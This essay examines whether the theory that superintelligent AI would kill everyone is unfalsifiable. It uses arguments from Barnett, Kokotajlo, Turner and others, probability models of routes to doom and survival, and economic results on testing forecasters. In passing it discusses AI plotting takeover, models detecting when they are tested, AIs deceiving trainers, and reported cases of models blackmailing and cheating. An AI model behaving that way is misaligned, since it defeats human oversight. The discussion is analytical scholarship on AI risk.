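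In other respects the AI dispute differs from Hick's parable. Both of his travellers will learn the truth if the city exists. In the AI dispute, the optimists could learn that they were right by living alongside superintelligent machines for long enough, but the pessimists could never confirm that they were right, because everyone would be dead. Hick's travellers also had no choice of road, whereas MIRI wants people to stop developing superintelligence. People would have to decide whether to stop before they knew the outcome, and the parable gives them no way of estimating it.

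### The argument premise by premise

The usual argument from unfalsifiability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The theory predicts nothing that anyone could observe before the end.
2. A theory of that kind deserves little credence.
3. So this theory deserves little credence.

Barnett and colleagues state the argument more carefully. They say the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has no testable consequences for systems that come before superintelligence. Instead of the second premise, they say that predictions are credible only if they follow from a theory supported by evidence. They also compare the method of Yudkowsky and Soares to theology because, in their view, the two develop untestable theories about idealised, extremely powerful beings, support them with long chains of abstract reasoning and parables, and conclude that humanity faces either salvation or total ruin.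 Barnett and colleagues would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, because that belief, though false, starts from things people have observed.

However, their essay argues both that the theory is untestable and that it would naturally predict murderous plots by today's AIs. If the theory does predict such plots, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the natural version of the theory has failed and that its supporters have retreated to a version that can't fail. That would be a complaint about how the supporters have defended the theory. Whether it is justified depends on what they predicted beforehand, which is a separate question.

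In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, S.K. argues that we shouldn't expect to see AIs plotting yet. No known AI can take over the world or survive without human help, so a present-day model would gain nothing by trying. S.K. adds that the best models can probably tell when someone is testing them. On this account, the absence of plots needn't trouble a believer in the theory. But S.K. also concedes much of the first premise, because the theory and its rivals then make the same prediction about whether today's systems will plot.

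#### Predictions compared with whose?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has published detailed forecasts about AI, rejects the first premise in a different way. He imagines a dog sitting in a burning room. Someone warns that the fire will grow and eventually kill the dog. If the fire grows, that is evidence against anyone who expected it to go out, but not against someone who agreed it would grow and thought the dog would somehow be all right. Kokotajlo thinks the same is true of AI. People who predicted catastrophe also predicted powerful, general, goal-directed machines when most others thought them impossible or very distant. He finds it frustrating that former sceptics now accept that such machines are coming but call the rest of the theory unfalsifiable.

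This is a fair reply to the claim that the pessimists never predicted anything, but the predictions he mentions support only the part of the theory about how capable AI will become. Barnett mostly accepts that part but doubts that capable machines will kill everyone. If both sides expected AI to become more capable, the fact that it has is no evidence against his view.

Martin Randall, a commenter in the same discussion, looked for predictions in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and found claims that an AI could make money, be charismatic, send a ship to Mars and cure cancer, among other things. He thought the list had aged very well but called its predictions unfalsifiable, because they concern what an AI *can* do. They set no deadline, so if Claude had turned out to have no charisma, a later AI might still have had some. People who expect AI to be both brilliant and harmless can also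 take just as much credit when one comes true.

#### Does being untestable make a theory improbable?

One of Kokotajlo's opponents defended the second premise by appealing to experience. If a preacher announces that God is about to destroy the world, the opponent argued, we should ask for a miracle or another supernatural prediction that comes true before we sell our possessions. People who didn't insist on such evidence have sold theirs for nothing. Kokotajlo answered that it depends on whether AI is more like the preacher's case or the burning room.

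The opponent's rule is sensible for someone who knows only that a claim is a prophecy. Most prophecies have been false, so it makes sense to start from a low probability. But that probability comes from the record of similar claims, and someone who examines the argument for a particular claim may find reasons to revise it.

Norton rejects the second premise. He thinks falsifiability is the wrong test, because a theory's credibility depends on how strongly the evidence supports it. Many worthless theories are falsifiable. Nineteenth-century books showed the Earth as a disc with the North Pole at its centre, which would put Africa and South America much farther apart than sailors found them to be. Dowsers claim that they can detect underground water with a stick, which is easy to test, and a German ministry paid for a trial of 500 of them in 1986. Their claims have repeatedly failed tests,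 and were poorly supported even before anyone tested them.

Norton also points to good science that fails Popper's test. The claim that there is an undiscovered chemical element between nitrogen and oxygen is unfalsifiable, because nobody can search the whole universe for one. But atomic physics gives a complete list of the possible elements, with no room for another between those two. The evidence for atomic physics therefore lets us reject the claim with great confidence, without having to call it unscientific.

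The second premise also has a logical problem. If we can't test beforehand whether superintelligence would kill everyone, then the claim that it would not is just as untestable as the claim that it would. A rule that lowered the probability of every untestable claim would have to lower both, which is impossible because their probabilities must add up to 100%.

A theory can be true even if some observers have no way to test it. Astronomers expect that in about 100 billion years the expansion of the universe will have carried all distant galaxies out of sight. Anyone living then would see a single galaxy surrounded by emptiness and couldn't test whether billions of others existed. It would be understandable, but wrong, for them to conclude that theirs was the only one.

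*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines an extreme version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In this version, almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. The paper takes no position on whether this is true, but identifies conditions that a formal model would have to meet to be informative about particular arguments for it. Based on these conditions, it suggests that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the processes behind the risk, whether or not the risk is real. If so, the lack of a scientific demonstration would be weak evidence against the risk and no evidence for it.

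#### Atoms

Atomism is the best historical example. Greek philosophers proposed in the fifth century BC that everything consists of tiny indivisible particles, but for roughly the next two thousand years nobody could test the idea, because the particles were supposed to be too small to detect. Norton thinks it would have been clumsy to dismiss atomism as pseudoscience, but that critics were right to be concerned that it couldn't be tested. Chemists and physicists found strong evidence for atoms in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

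This helps defenders of an untestable theory only a little. Until that evidence came, atomism was, in Norton's words, "merely pleasant, plausible speculation". Someone who was 95% sure of it in 1600 would have been right by luck. Others at the time were just as sure that everything was made of earth, air, fire and water, and could have defended their view in the same way.

Atomism also became testable only when scientists made it more specific. John Dalton proposed that each element has atoms of its own weight, which join in small whole numbers. This implied, for example, that a given weight of carbon should combine with exactly twice as much oxygen in one of its two common gases as in the other, and chemists could check that with a balance. The ancient idea that matter consists of small particles had no such consequence. Barnett and colleagues ask supporters of a theory of AI motives to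 make it more specific in the same way, by saying what it implies for today's systems.

#### Theories with many routes to the same end

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that many different paths lead to the same outcome, and a critic might suspect that no evidence could count against such an argument. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, makes this charge against Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It describes their case as a list of possibilities that all lead to extinction, with a new one added whenever someone rules one out.

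But evidence can still weaken a prediction that could come true by several routes. Suppose a pessimist believes in five independent routes to extinction, each with a 20% chance of causing it. The chance of extinction is then 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If somebody shows that one route is impossible, it falls to 59%, and if they rule out three, it falls to 36%. There is nothing wrong with believing that something can happen in several ways, but a pessimist who still says 67% after routes have been ruled out, or who always finds a new route to replace a lost one, isn't responding to evidence.

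Norton recommends treating unfalsifiability roughly this way, as a symptom that calls for a closer look. The theory may be so disconnected from experience that no evidence could bear on it, like speculation about a universe before the Big Bang. Or the evidence may have gone against it and its supporters may be making excuses, as when a physicist suggested in 1911 that dowsers must be clairvoyant.

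A weaker form of the second premise holds. An untestable theory may be true and have good arguments behind it, but tests are the main way people discover that seemingly good arguments are wrong. Without them, it is hard to justify a probability as high as 80% or 95%, whether for the claim that superintelligence would be safe or for the claim that it would be deadly. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees with Barnett and colleagues about the need for testable predictions, but reaches a similar position for a different reason, which is that pessimists offer very different arguments from one another. It doesn't count this as much evidence against the danger, because the field is so young, but does treat it as a reason to be wary of assigning high probabilities to doom.

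A lower probability of catastrophe may not change the decision, either. S.K. argues that even if superintelligence had a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, building it before making the risk negligible would be a bad idea.

### Whether the optimist's theory is equally unfalsifiable

After talking with Barnett in person, Kokotajlo proposed that nobody can properly call a theory unfalsifiable on its own. At most, the word can mean that the theory makes the same predictions as some other theory, which is then unfalsifiable too. So if we can't test the theory that AI will kill everyone until it is too late, the same is true of the theory that AI will be fine. Kokotajlo thinks Barnett should instead say that he finds doom improbable for other reasons, and that he doesn't expect to change his mind because both theories predict the same things for now.

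He still finds the accusation useful when it is about people. Fortune tellers and pundits avoid saying anything their listeners don't already expect, whereas good forecasters look for disagreements and offer bets on them. He judged MIRI to be better than the average intellectual by this measure, though not the best in the field. Barnett told Kokotajlo that he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's own views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo described his views as similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. He puts the chance of literal extinction below 50%, and the chance of something comparably bad above 50%. So at least a milder version of the theory can come with predictions about the years before the end state.

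Randall replied that falsifiability isn't symmetric, and gave two counterexamples.

One theory is that Jesus will come again, and another is that he won't. If he comes tomorrow, the first is confirmed and the second is refuted. If he doesn't, neither is refuted. So over any finite period, only the theory that he won't come again can be falsified.

Kokotajlo answered with an argument from probability. Someone who believes that Jesus will return presumably thinks there is a small chance it will happen tomorrow, while someone who disbelieves it thinks there is almost none. Each day without a return is therefore slight evidence against the belief, and enough such days would refute it for practical purposes. For example, if the believer gives each day a one-in-a-million chance, ten years without a return lower the odds on the belief by only 0.4%, but two thousand years cut them roughly in half.

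This works for any believer who commits to such a number. But the doctrine doesn't give one, and a believer who gives each day a chance of one in a billion should be almost as confident after two thousand years as at the start. A long enough wait will count heavily against the belief for any fixed set of dates and probabilities. But Randall has the stronger argument about "some day", because its supporters can always choose later dates, so no particular wait will count heavily against it.

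His other example has three theories, each starting from some story about the world. The first implies that the sky is green, the second that it is not green, and the third that it could be either. Looking at the sky can contradict either of the first two but never the third. Kokotajlo answered that we have to ask what the vague theory is competing with. If its rival is based on a different story but also allows any colour, looking at the sky can't help us choose between them, but it can if the rival predicts a blue sky. Suppose the vague theory gives blue a probability of 50% and the rival gives it 100%. Seeing a blue sky then doubles the odds of the rival relative to the vague theory, even though it doesn't contradict the vague theory.

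That answer correctly explains what is wrong with vague theories. A theory that spreads its probability over every outcome becomes less probable relative to any rival that gave the actual outcome a higher probability. No outcome can refute the vague theory, but evidence can still make it very improbable.

Part of the dispute is over what "falsifiable" means. Randall uses it in the ordinary sense, that an observation could logically contradict the theory, and would call two theories with the same predictions "indistinguishable". He pointed out that Barnett used the word this way too, so it was unfair to accuse Barnett of misusing it. Kokotajlo objected that in this sense even the leading theories of cosmology are unfalsifiable. They allow a tiny chance that randomly moving particles will form a brain with any possible memories and experiences, so strictly speaking no experience could contradict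 them. Randall answered that these theories come with background assumptions, including that the observer isn't such a brain.

Randall is right about the word "unfalsifiable", but Kokotajlo is right about what should change our minds. While two theories predict the same events, the passing years can't favour either, so an optimist can't count those years as a success for optimism. One theory may still be more probable than the other, because they may have started from very different priors. The next problem is how to choose between them in that case. It also isn't settled that the theories do predict the same events. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to become powerful gradually, with engineers finding and fixing problems on the way, and people can watch for that.

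### Turner's argument about rising confidence

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that MIRI's theory must have been falsifiable all along. He thought MIRI's researchers had grown more confident over the years. By the rules of probability, an observation can raise confidence in a theory only if it was more probable under that theory than under the alternatives. So the researchers must have seen something that favoured their theory, and seeing the opposite should have made them less confident.

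The rule behind this is that the probability a person gives a theory now must equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The possible results therefore cannot all count in favour of the theory. Suppose someone gives a theory 60% and thinks an experiment has a 50% chance of succeeding. If a success would raise the theory to 80%, a failure has to lower it to 40%. If they were instead 90% sure of a success, and a success would raise the theory only to 62%, a failure would have to lower it to 42%.

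Turner added that people sympathetic to MIRI tend to deny that their theory was falsifiable. He thinks that if so, they can't change their probabilities in response to how language models have turned out. If a theory predicts nothing about language models, the models' success or failure can't be evidence for or against it.

Another researcher, whose team mostly does experiments, replied that observations aren't the only thing that changes minds, since a mathematician can come to know a theorem without observing anything new about the world. This is correct, and Turner's rule doesn't cover it because it assumes a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from what they know. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay similarly argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear,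 or may be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. The commenter wrote that if a person can already think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is enough reason to be concerned that a superhuman one might do so.

Reasoning can fail too. Informal arguments about machines that don't exist yet contain many steps that nobody can check the way mathematicians check a proof, line by line. And someone who expects more thinking to make them more pessimistic should already be more pessimistic.

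The comparison to a mathematician also fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, because they cite observations of AI models blackmailing and cheating. If they treat such cases as support, they can't also hold that the absence of such cases would have left their confidence unchanged. Turner's argument doesn't apply to pessimists who don't appeal to observations, or whose confidence never rose.

One person in the discussion said they had grown more pessimistic over time because they kept seeing bad arguments about AI and flaws in one hopeful plan after another. They derived some predictions from this, such as that there would still be no clear theory of how to align an AI. A breakthrough would refute that prediction, but Barnett and colleagues wouldn't be surprised either if nobody found such a theory. They expect to manage without one, since in their account OpenAI made its models far more controllable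 by releasing them, noticing problems and patching them.

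## Choosing between rivals that expect the same things for years

Suppose that in 2015 someone gave an 80% chance to the theory that AI progress would soon stall, 10% to the theory that machines would become far more capable than people and kill everyone, and 10% to the theory that they would become just as capable and make everyone better off. Years of rapid progress followed. If such progress had a probability of 10% under the first theory and 90% under each of the others, her probability of a stall should fall to about 31%, while her probabilities of catastrophe and prosperity should each rise to about 35%.

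Someone who thought catastrophe and prosperity equally likely in 2015 now has equally good reason to be more worried and more hopeful, because both theories predicted the progress made since then. The odds between the two outcomes are still 1 to 1. A pessimist may be right that this progress has made catastrophe more probable, but that is no argument against an optimist who expected the same progress.

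So the choice between them still depends on priors, but people can have evidence from elsewhere, or other good reasons, for giving one untested end state more probability than another, although each kind of reason has also misled people.

### Premises that people have already tested

Someone who thought the Sun would shine forever would expect almost the same sunlight over the next thousand years as an astronomer who expects it to run out of hydrogen in about five billion years. We can choose between these two views by looking at other stars. All the stars in a cluster formed at about the same time, and heavy stars use up their hydrogen sooner than light ones. In a young cluster only the heaviest stars have swollen into red giants, while in older clusters lighter ones have too. These observations support the astronomer's theory long before the Sun runs out of hydrogen.

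In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, predicted a much earlier end, also from well-tested physics. The Sun can radiate only the energy it has, and the only large enough source he knew of was the heat produced as gravity pulled its matter together. He calculated that the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years. He thought it couldn't support life here for many million more years unless it had some unknown source of energy. In the 1920s and 1930s physicists worked out that this source was nuclear fusion. The laws Kelvin relied on were true, but his conclusion also depended on knowing all the Sun's energy sources, and he didn't know about fusion.

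Yudkowsky and Soares try to support their case by analogy with nuclear reactors, space probes and computer security, three fields in which small mistakes can be disastrous or be discovered too late to fix. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds these analogies weaker than they appear. For example, one could answer that nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, while the precursors of superintelligence have so far mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI training to natural selection, but evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check the results and make changes.

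These replies show that the theory gets much less support from similar cases than the theory of the Sun does, though they don't show that it will be easy to give an AI the right goals. A star cluster contains actual stars, some of them very like the Sun, whereas a reactor resembles a superintelligence only in being hard to control. Barnett's case has the same weakness, because its support comes from cars and electricity.

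### Steps that must all hold

If a conclusion depends on five steps, each with a probability of 90% given the ones before it, its probability is 0.9^5, or about 59%. At 70% for each step, it falls to about 17%. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that depended on the five premises set out earlier, each would need a probability of about 99.9%.

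Counting steps is most useful when one theory contains another and adds something to it. Suppose one person predicts that a nuclear war would cause a worldwide famine, because burning cities would send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests. Another predicts that this famine would kill everyone. However likely the famine is, the second prediction can't be more probable than the first, because it is true only if the war would cause the famine and nobody would survive it. In the same way, "AI will take control and then kill everyone" can't be more probable than "AI will take control".

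In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. One surprising result doesn't prove 2% was unreasonable, but the method was flawed, because a candidate who gets through five stages has shown he is stronger than he seemed. So his chance at the sixth should be well above even.

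Suppose an observer thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the first stage, the candidate's chance of passing any given stage is 50%. Multiplying 50% by itself for six stages gives 1.6%, but the candidate's real chance of passing all six is about 27%.

A critic can make any argument look weak by splitting it into smaller steps and multiplying their probabilities. Ten steps at 90% each come to about 35%, even if they are all parts of a single claim that deserves 90%. Sceptics about AI often distrust arguments with many steps, and they are right to if the steps are separate and uncertain.

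### Separate routes to the same end

Extra routes raise the probability of an ending. Three independent routes with a 20% chance each give 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%.

Suppose one person expects all of today's sixty-year-olds to die before they reach 130, and another expects many of them to reach 150 because doctors will learn to cure cancer. They might agree about the next twenty years. The first person has the stronger case because people can die in many ways, and a cure for cancer would still leave heart disease, strokes, infections and falls. Demographers have estimated that a complete cure would lengthen the average life by only about three years.

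Multiplying together each route's chance of failing gives too low a figure if a single cause can block them all. A Boeing 747 has four engines and can keep flying if one fails, so it has several routes to a safe landing. In June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped within minutes of each other because the plane had flown into volcanic ash near Java. (The crew restarted them and landed in Jakarta.) Multiplying four small chances of engine failure would have made this seem practically impossible.

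The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat humanity's safety from AI as having four such engines. People survive if AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard, or because everyone agrees to ban it. If it does become extremely powerful, they survive if its goals keep it from destroying them, or if they can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. To estimate the chance of that, they multiply the probabilities of the failures, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have already failed. Here are five of their examples, with the chance that each layer works:

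| Whose estimate | Science too hard | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Believer in safe goals | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

These figures cover a few thousand years, and "destroyed" includes a drastic fall in population or people losing the ability to control their own lives. So even the pessimist's 66% is not a forecast that everyone will die this century.

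Because the estimates are multiplied, modest disagreements about each layer become enormous disagreements about the ending. Cappelen and colleagues partly allow for shared causes by asking for the chance of each failure given the earlier ones, but this works only if the people supplying the numbers apply that condition. Cappelen and colleagues also note that an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder both to oversee and to give safe goals. Someone who estimated the last two layers separately could therefore make the same mistake as the person who multiplied the engine failures.

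### Whether the argument about AI is a chain or a set of routes

If doom requires four failures, preventing any one of them is enough for survival. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, thinks instead that survival requires several things to go right, and that a failure in any of them leads to ruin. He thinks somebody must find a way of deploying the first very capable AI that prevents global destruction, engineers must solve the technical problem of its goals, and the organisation in charge must be able to handle it safely. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

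The structure of an estimate can matter more than the probabilities put into it. Someone who thinks doom requires four failures, and gives each an even chance, gets a 6% chance of doom. Someone who thinks survival requires four successes, and also gives each an even chance, gets 94%. Both might think they were being cautious by choosing 50% each time. To tell which structure is right, we have to ask whether each failure would be enough by itself to cause doom.

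When the question is put this way, the two accounts mostly fit together. If AI research runs into a permanent scientific barrier, people survive whatever state the organisations are in, so Soares's conditions matter only if there is neither a barrier nor a ban. Once someone is about to build the AI, success may well require several things at once, in which case there are several ways to fail. The argument for doom therefore needs every one of its steps to be true, but some of those steps can be true in more than one way.

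MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) relies partly on the claim that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people. Such an AI might have several advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, and any one of them might be enough. If it had five independent advantages, each with a 50% chance of being enough, the claim would have about a 97% chance of being true.

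But extra routes strengthen only the link they belong to. Suppose four links each have a probability of 97% and the fifth, that the AI's goals would turn out badly for people, has a probability of 30%. The whole chain then has a probability of about 27%, and making the AI even cleverer could not raise it above 30%. MIRI's extra routes support a claim about ability, and Barnett already accepts much of what pessimists say about ability. Extra routes would do more to persuade him if they supported the claims about goals or about having no second try. On the claim about having no second try, Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why the divide between safe testing and the real thing should be so sharp.

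Scenarios also have to lead to the same outcome before we can add them together as support for a forecast. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly for the United States or for humanity, and to consider what could have led to that. The exercise is useful, but many things could cause a terrible decade without killing everyone, so a long list of such scenarios supports a forecast of trouble far more than a forecast of extinction.

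### A rival stated just as exactly

In the early twentieth century, most geologists thought the continents had never moved sideways. This looked safer than Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents had once formed a single mass and drifted apart, partly because the geologists had left out what their own view committed them to. The same fossils turn up on both sides of the South Atlantic, and to explain them the geologists had to add that strips of land had once crossed the ocean and then sunk. Wegener pointed out that continental rock is too light to sink into the ocean floor.

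Cappelen and colleagues want optimists about AI to explain how they expect humanity to survive, not just criticise stories in which machines destroy it. Those stories sound speculative, but anyone who rejects all of them must believe that people survive somehow, and a story of survival may be just as speculative.

Each way humanity might survive AI has its own difficulty. For the science to prove too hard, the money and talent now going into AI would have to fail to produce more capable systems. A ban needs every country to agree, although each would gain by breaking it. It is hard to expect AIs to have safe goals when they compete with people for resources and people plan to keep them under control. Oversight has to be almost perfect, because small risks add up. A steady risk of 0.1% a year would leave only a 14% chance of surviving 2,000 years. AI might help to keep reducing that risk,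 but Cappelen and colleagues expect its new abilities to sometimes exceed what the available safety methods can handle.

A rival theory doesn't always have to be exact, though. Many geologists in Kelvin's day thought, from the rocks, that the Earth was much older than his figure allowed. They were right, even though his theory was more exact and they couldn't say what else might have kept the Sun hot. An explanation as unsatisfying as "something we haven't thought of" can still be probable, because it covers a great many possibilities, even if each one is improbable.

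Optimists, too, may give each survival story a small chance and still think that one of them will probably come true. Pessimists should have the same freedom to predict an outcome without saying which path leads to it. Yudkowsky and Soares use this freedom when they decline to say exactly how a superintelligence would win.

### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case, and the law settles this before anybody has heard the evidence. Regulators have similar rules. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, where the law required it to show that the drug was safe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, found its evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. The drug was later found to have harmed more than 10,000 unborn babies, nearly all in other countries. If Kelsey had been required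 to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, the company could have started selling it long before anyone knew about this harm.

But a burden of proof is a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, and it is a mistake to treat it as evidence. A jury that thinks a defendant is 85% likely to be guilty should acquit, but an observer would be wrong to conclude from the acquittal that the defendant was probably innocent.

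No law assigns the burden of proof in the argument about AI, and each side tries to place it on the other. Barnett and colleagues place it on those who predict murder by AI. Cappelen and colleagues say openly that starting from survival stories places it on the sceptics. Each side could appeal to the principle that anyone proposing a drastic change should have to justify it, because both building superintelligence and stopping all such research worldwide would be drastic changes.

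A fairer way to set the burden is to ask what each mistake would cost. Suppose that going ahead with AI would bring a loss L if the pessimists are right, and that halting it would bring a loss C if they are wrong. If p is the probability that they are right, halting is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. People who disagree about L and C may set different thresholds, so they can disagree about what to do even if they agree about p. Kraus thinks nobody knows enough to be as confident as Yudkowsky, but also that sceptics can't declare victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. These two judgements are compatible because the first is about p and the second is about the threshold.

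### What each theory rules out

In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed the steady-state theory, in which new matter keeps forming as the universe expands, so that the universe will always look much the same. The big-bang theory predicts that the universe will become emptier. Nobody could live long enough to see the difference, but the steady-state theory also ruled out a past in which the universe looked very different. Astronomers could check this because the radiation they receive from distant objects left those objects long ago. By the mid-1960s they had found too many faint radio sources for the steady-state theory, and a background of microwaves that it had not predicted.

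The steady-state theory ruled out more possible observations than its rival did. This exactness was a virtue because it let people find out within twenty years that the theory was wrong. If its predictions had held up, it would have deserved more credit than a theory that could have fit any result.

A forecaster who knows that people respect this kind of boldness can exploit it by ruling out outcomes at random. Economists have worked out how well a forecaster who knows nothing could do with this strategy.

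### How an ignorant expert can pass the test

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, imagine a tester, Alice, and a self-declared expert, Bob. Alice doesn't know whether Bob understands the process he claims to predict. She will pay him only for a falsifiable theory and will punish him if events contradict it.

In each period one of a finite number of outcomes occurs. A theory is a rule that takes the outcomes so far and gives a probability for each possible next outcome. It counts as falsifiable if, after every finite history, there is some finite continuation to which it gives a probability of zero. So however long the theory has survived, further outcomes could still contradict it.

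Bob decides whether to submit a theory before anything has happened, and he can't revise it later. A falsifiable theory earns him a reward worth u. If events ever contradict it, he also incurs a penalty worth d, leaving him with u − d. If he submits nothing, he gets nothing. The theorem is that for any positive u and d, Bob can choose a falsifiable theory at random in a way that gives him a positive expected payoff, whatever sequence of outcomes follows.

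The assumptions deliberately put Bob in a difficult position. He has no knowledge of the process. Alice collects and checks data forever, and she can make the penalty as large as she likes. A penalty far in the future hurts Bob as much as one today. He is also extremely pessimistic, judging any plan by its expected payoff on the worst possible sequence of outcomes. If Bob accepts Alice's terms under these assumptions, an ignorant expert in an easier position would accept them too.

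A single draw from an urn shows how choosing at random can protect against the worst case. Suppose the urn holds balls of up to ten colours and Bob, who has never looked inside, must name a colour that Alice won't draw. If he always said "red", he would be certain to be wrong when all the balls were red. If he picks one of the ten colours at random, he has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, whatever the urn contains. If he is paid £6 for naming a colour and loses £50 when he is wrong, he can expect to gain £1.

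Alice can't solve this by paying less. An expert who has looked inside the urn and seen equal numbers of all ten colours also has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, so he too would refuse if the reward were below £5. Making Bob rule out more colours doesn't help either. If he has to rule out three, he will be wrong three times in ten, but so will that expert, and Alice has to raise the reward to keep the expert.

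With endless data, Bob needs a theory that keeps ruling things out. Suppose the outcomes are coin tosses. Bob divides the future into blocks of 10 tosses, 11, 12 and so on. For each block he picks one exact sequence at random and declares it impossible. The first block has 1,024 possible sequences, so his chance of being caught there is 1/1,024. That chance halves with each new block, so the total chance that he is ever caught is at most 1/512, or about 0.2%, however the coin lands. If the penalty is a thousand times the reward, he can start with a block of 11 tosses, which brings the total below one in a thousand and makes the bargain worth accepting.

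Bob's theory is falsifiable but worthless. Olszewski and Sandroni show that Alice can't use falsifiability to tell whether the person who produced a theory knew anything. Their theorem doesn't show that Popper was wrong about theories, and they accept that falsifiability still separates theories that data could refute from theories that data could not. It is also a useful standard for an honest expert who wants people to reject his theory if it is false. Real theorists rarely choose their theories by lottery, but a large crowd can have the same effect by accident. If thousands of people sincerely publish different bold theories that each rule out something very specific, most of the theories may survive for a long time even if none of those people knew anything.

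It doesn't help if Alice instead pays Bob whenever the data agree with his theory. Olszewski and Sandroni prove, under a technical condition on the payments, that an ignorant expert will accept any such contract that an informed one would accept. They also prove that if learning about the process costs Bob anything, he will prefer to stay ignorant and pick a theory at random.

One unusual contract does work. In its simplest version, Alice watches swans. She uses Bob's theory to choose a number of white swans so large that, according to the theory, a run of that length followed by a swan of another colour is very unlikely. She pays him a little in advance and fines him if it happens. Bob accepts if he is informed, since he knows the fine is unlikely, but refuses if he is ignorant and extremely pessimistic, because for any way of picking theories at random, some run is long enough to make the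 fine probable. The weakness of this version is that Bob is fined only if one of these odd sequences occurs.

*Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys many results about tests that are sure to pass forecasts from a correct model. An expert who knows only how such a test works can often pass it too.

### Setting one forecaster against another

The results are more encouraging if Alice can compare two experts. In *Comparative testing of experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proposed a test in which Alice multiplies the probabilities each expert gave to what happened, and chooses the expert with the larger product. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to experts instead of theories. If one expert knows the true probabilities, an uninformed rival is unlikely to win unless his forecasts were close to the informed expert's in all but a limited number of periods. That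 limit doesn't depend on how the rival chooses his forecasts, so Alice needs only a finite amount of data.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, compared experts by calibration, which requires that events an expert gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. An ignorant expert can pass an ordinary calibration test by randomising forecasts. But suppose we look only at the months for which one expert gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and the other gave 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one expert must eventually fail the test.

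They proved that an expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test, in the sense of having a probability of 1, whatever the others do. When such an expert takes part, an ignorant one fails for nearly every process that nature might be following. ("Nearly every" has a technical meaning here. The exceptions form a set that is small in a topological sense.)

The closer the forecasts are, the more data this takes. If the true chance is 40% every month, it will typically take about 130 months for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favor of the expert who says 40% over the one who says 30%.

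Both tests are weaker when neither expert knows anything. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's method picks a winner even if both experts are frauds. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of their test that two frauds can hardly ever both pass, but it sometimes fails real experts and assumes that the frauds don't coordinate their guesses. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) cites a later proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that two ignorant experts, acting independently, can both pass a comparative test, even one with infinitely many observations. So comparing forecasters can show who did better, but the winner may still know very little.

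### When there is only one event

Most of these methods need a long series of outcomes on which the experts disagree. Human extinction can happen only once, and until it does, the pessimist and the optimist may agree about everything Alice can observe. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, note that a comparison must be inconclusive if two experts' forecasts always agree. The test could favour one of them only for some reason other than their forecasts.

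Some contracts need only one outcome. In Barreras and Riascos's contract, Alice grades both experts with the Brier score, which rewards an expert for giving a high probability to what happens. Each expert receives his score minus his rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert accepts because he expects to score at least as well as anyone else, while an ignorant expert who assumes the worst case refuses because his rival might be informed.

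The two sides of the AI dispute could be offered the same bet, with the optimist putting the chance of extinction at 20% and the pessimist at 80%. The optimist would score 1.2 points more than the pessimist if people survive, and 1.2 points less if they don't. Each expects to gain 0.72 points on average, so on paper both should be glad to sign. But the pessimist could never collect, because he wins only if nobody is left to pay him, and he would have to pay if people survive. Alice could therefore learn nothing about what he knows from his refusal to sign.

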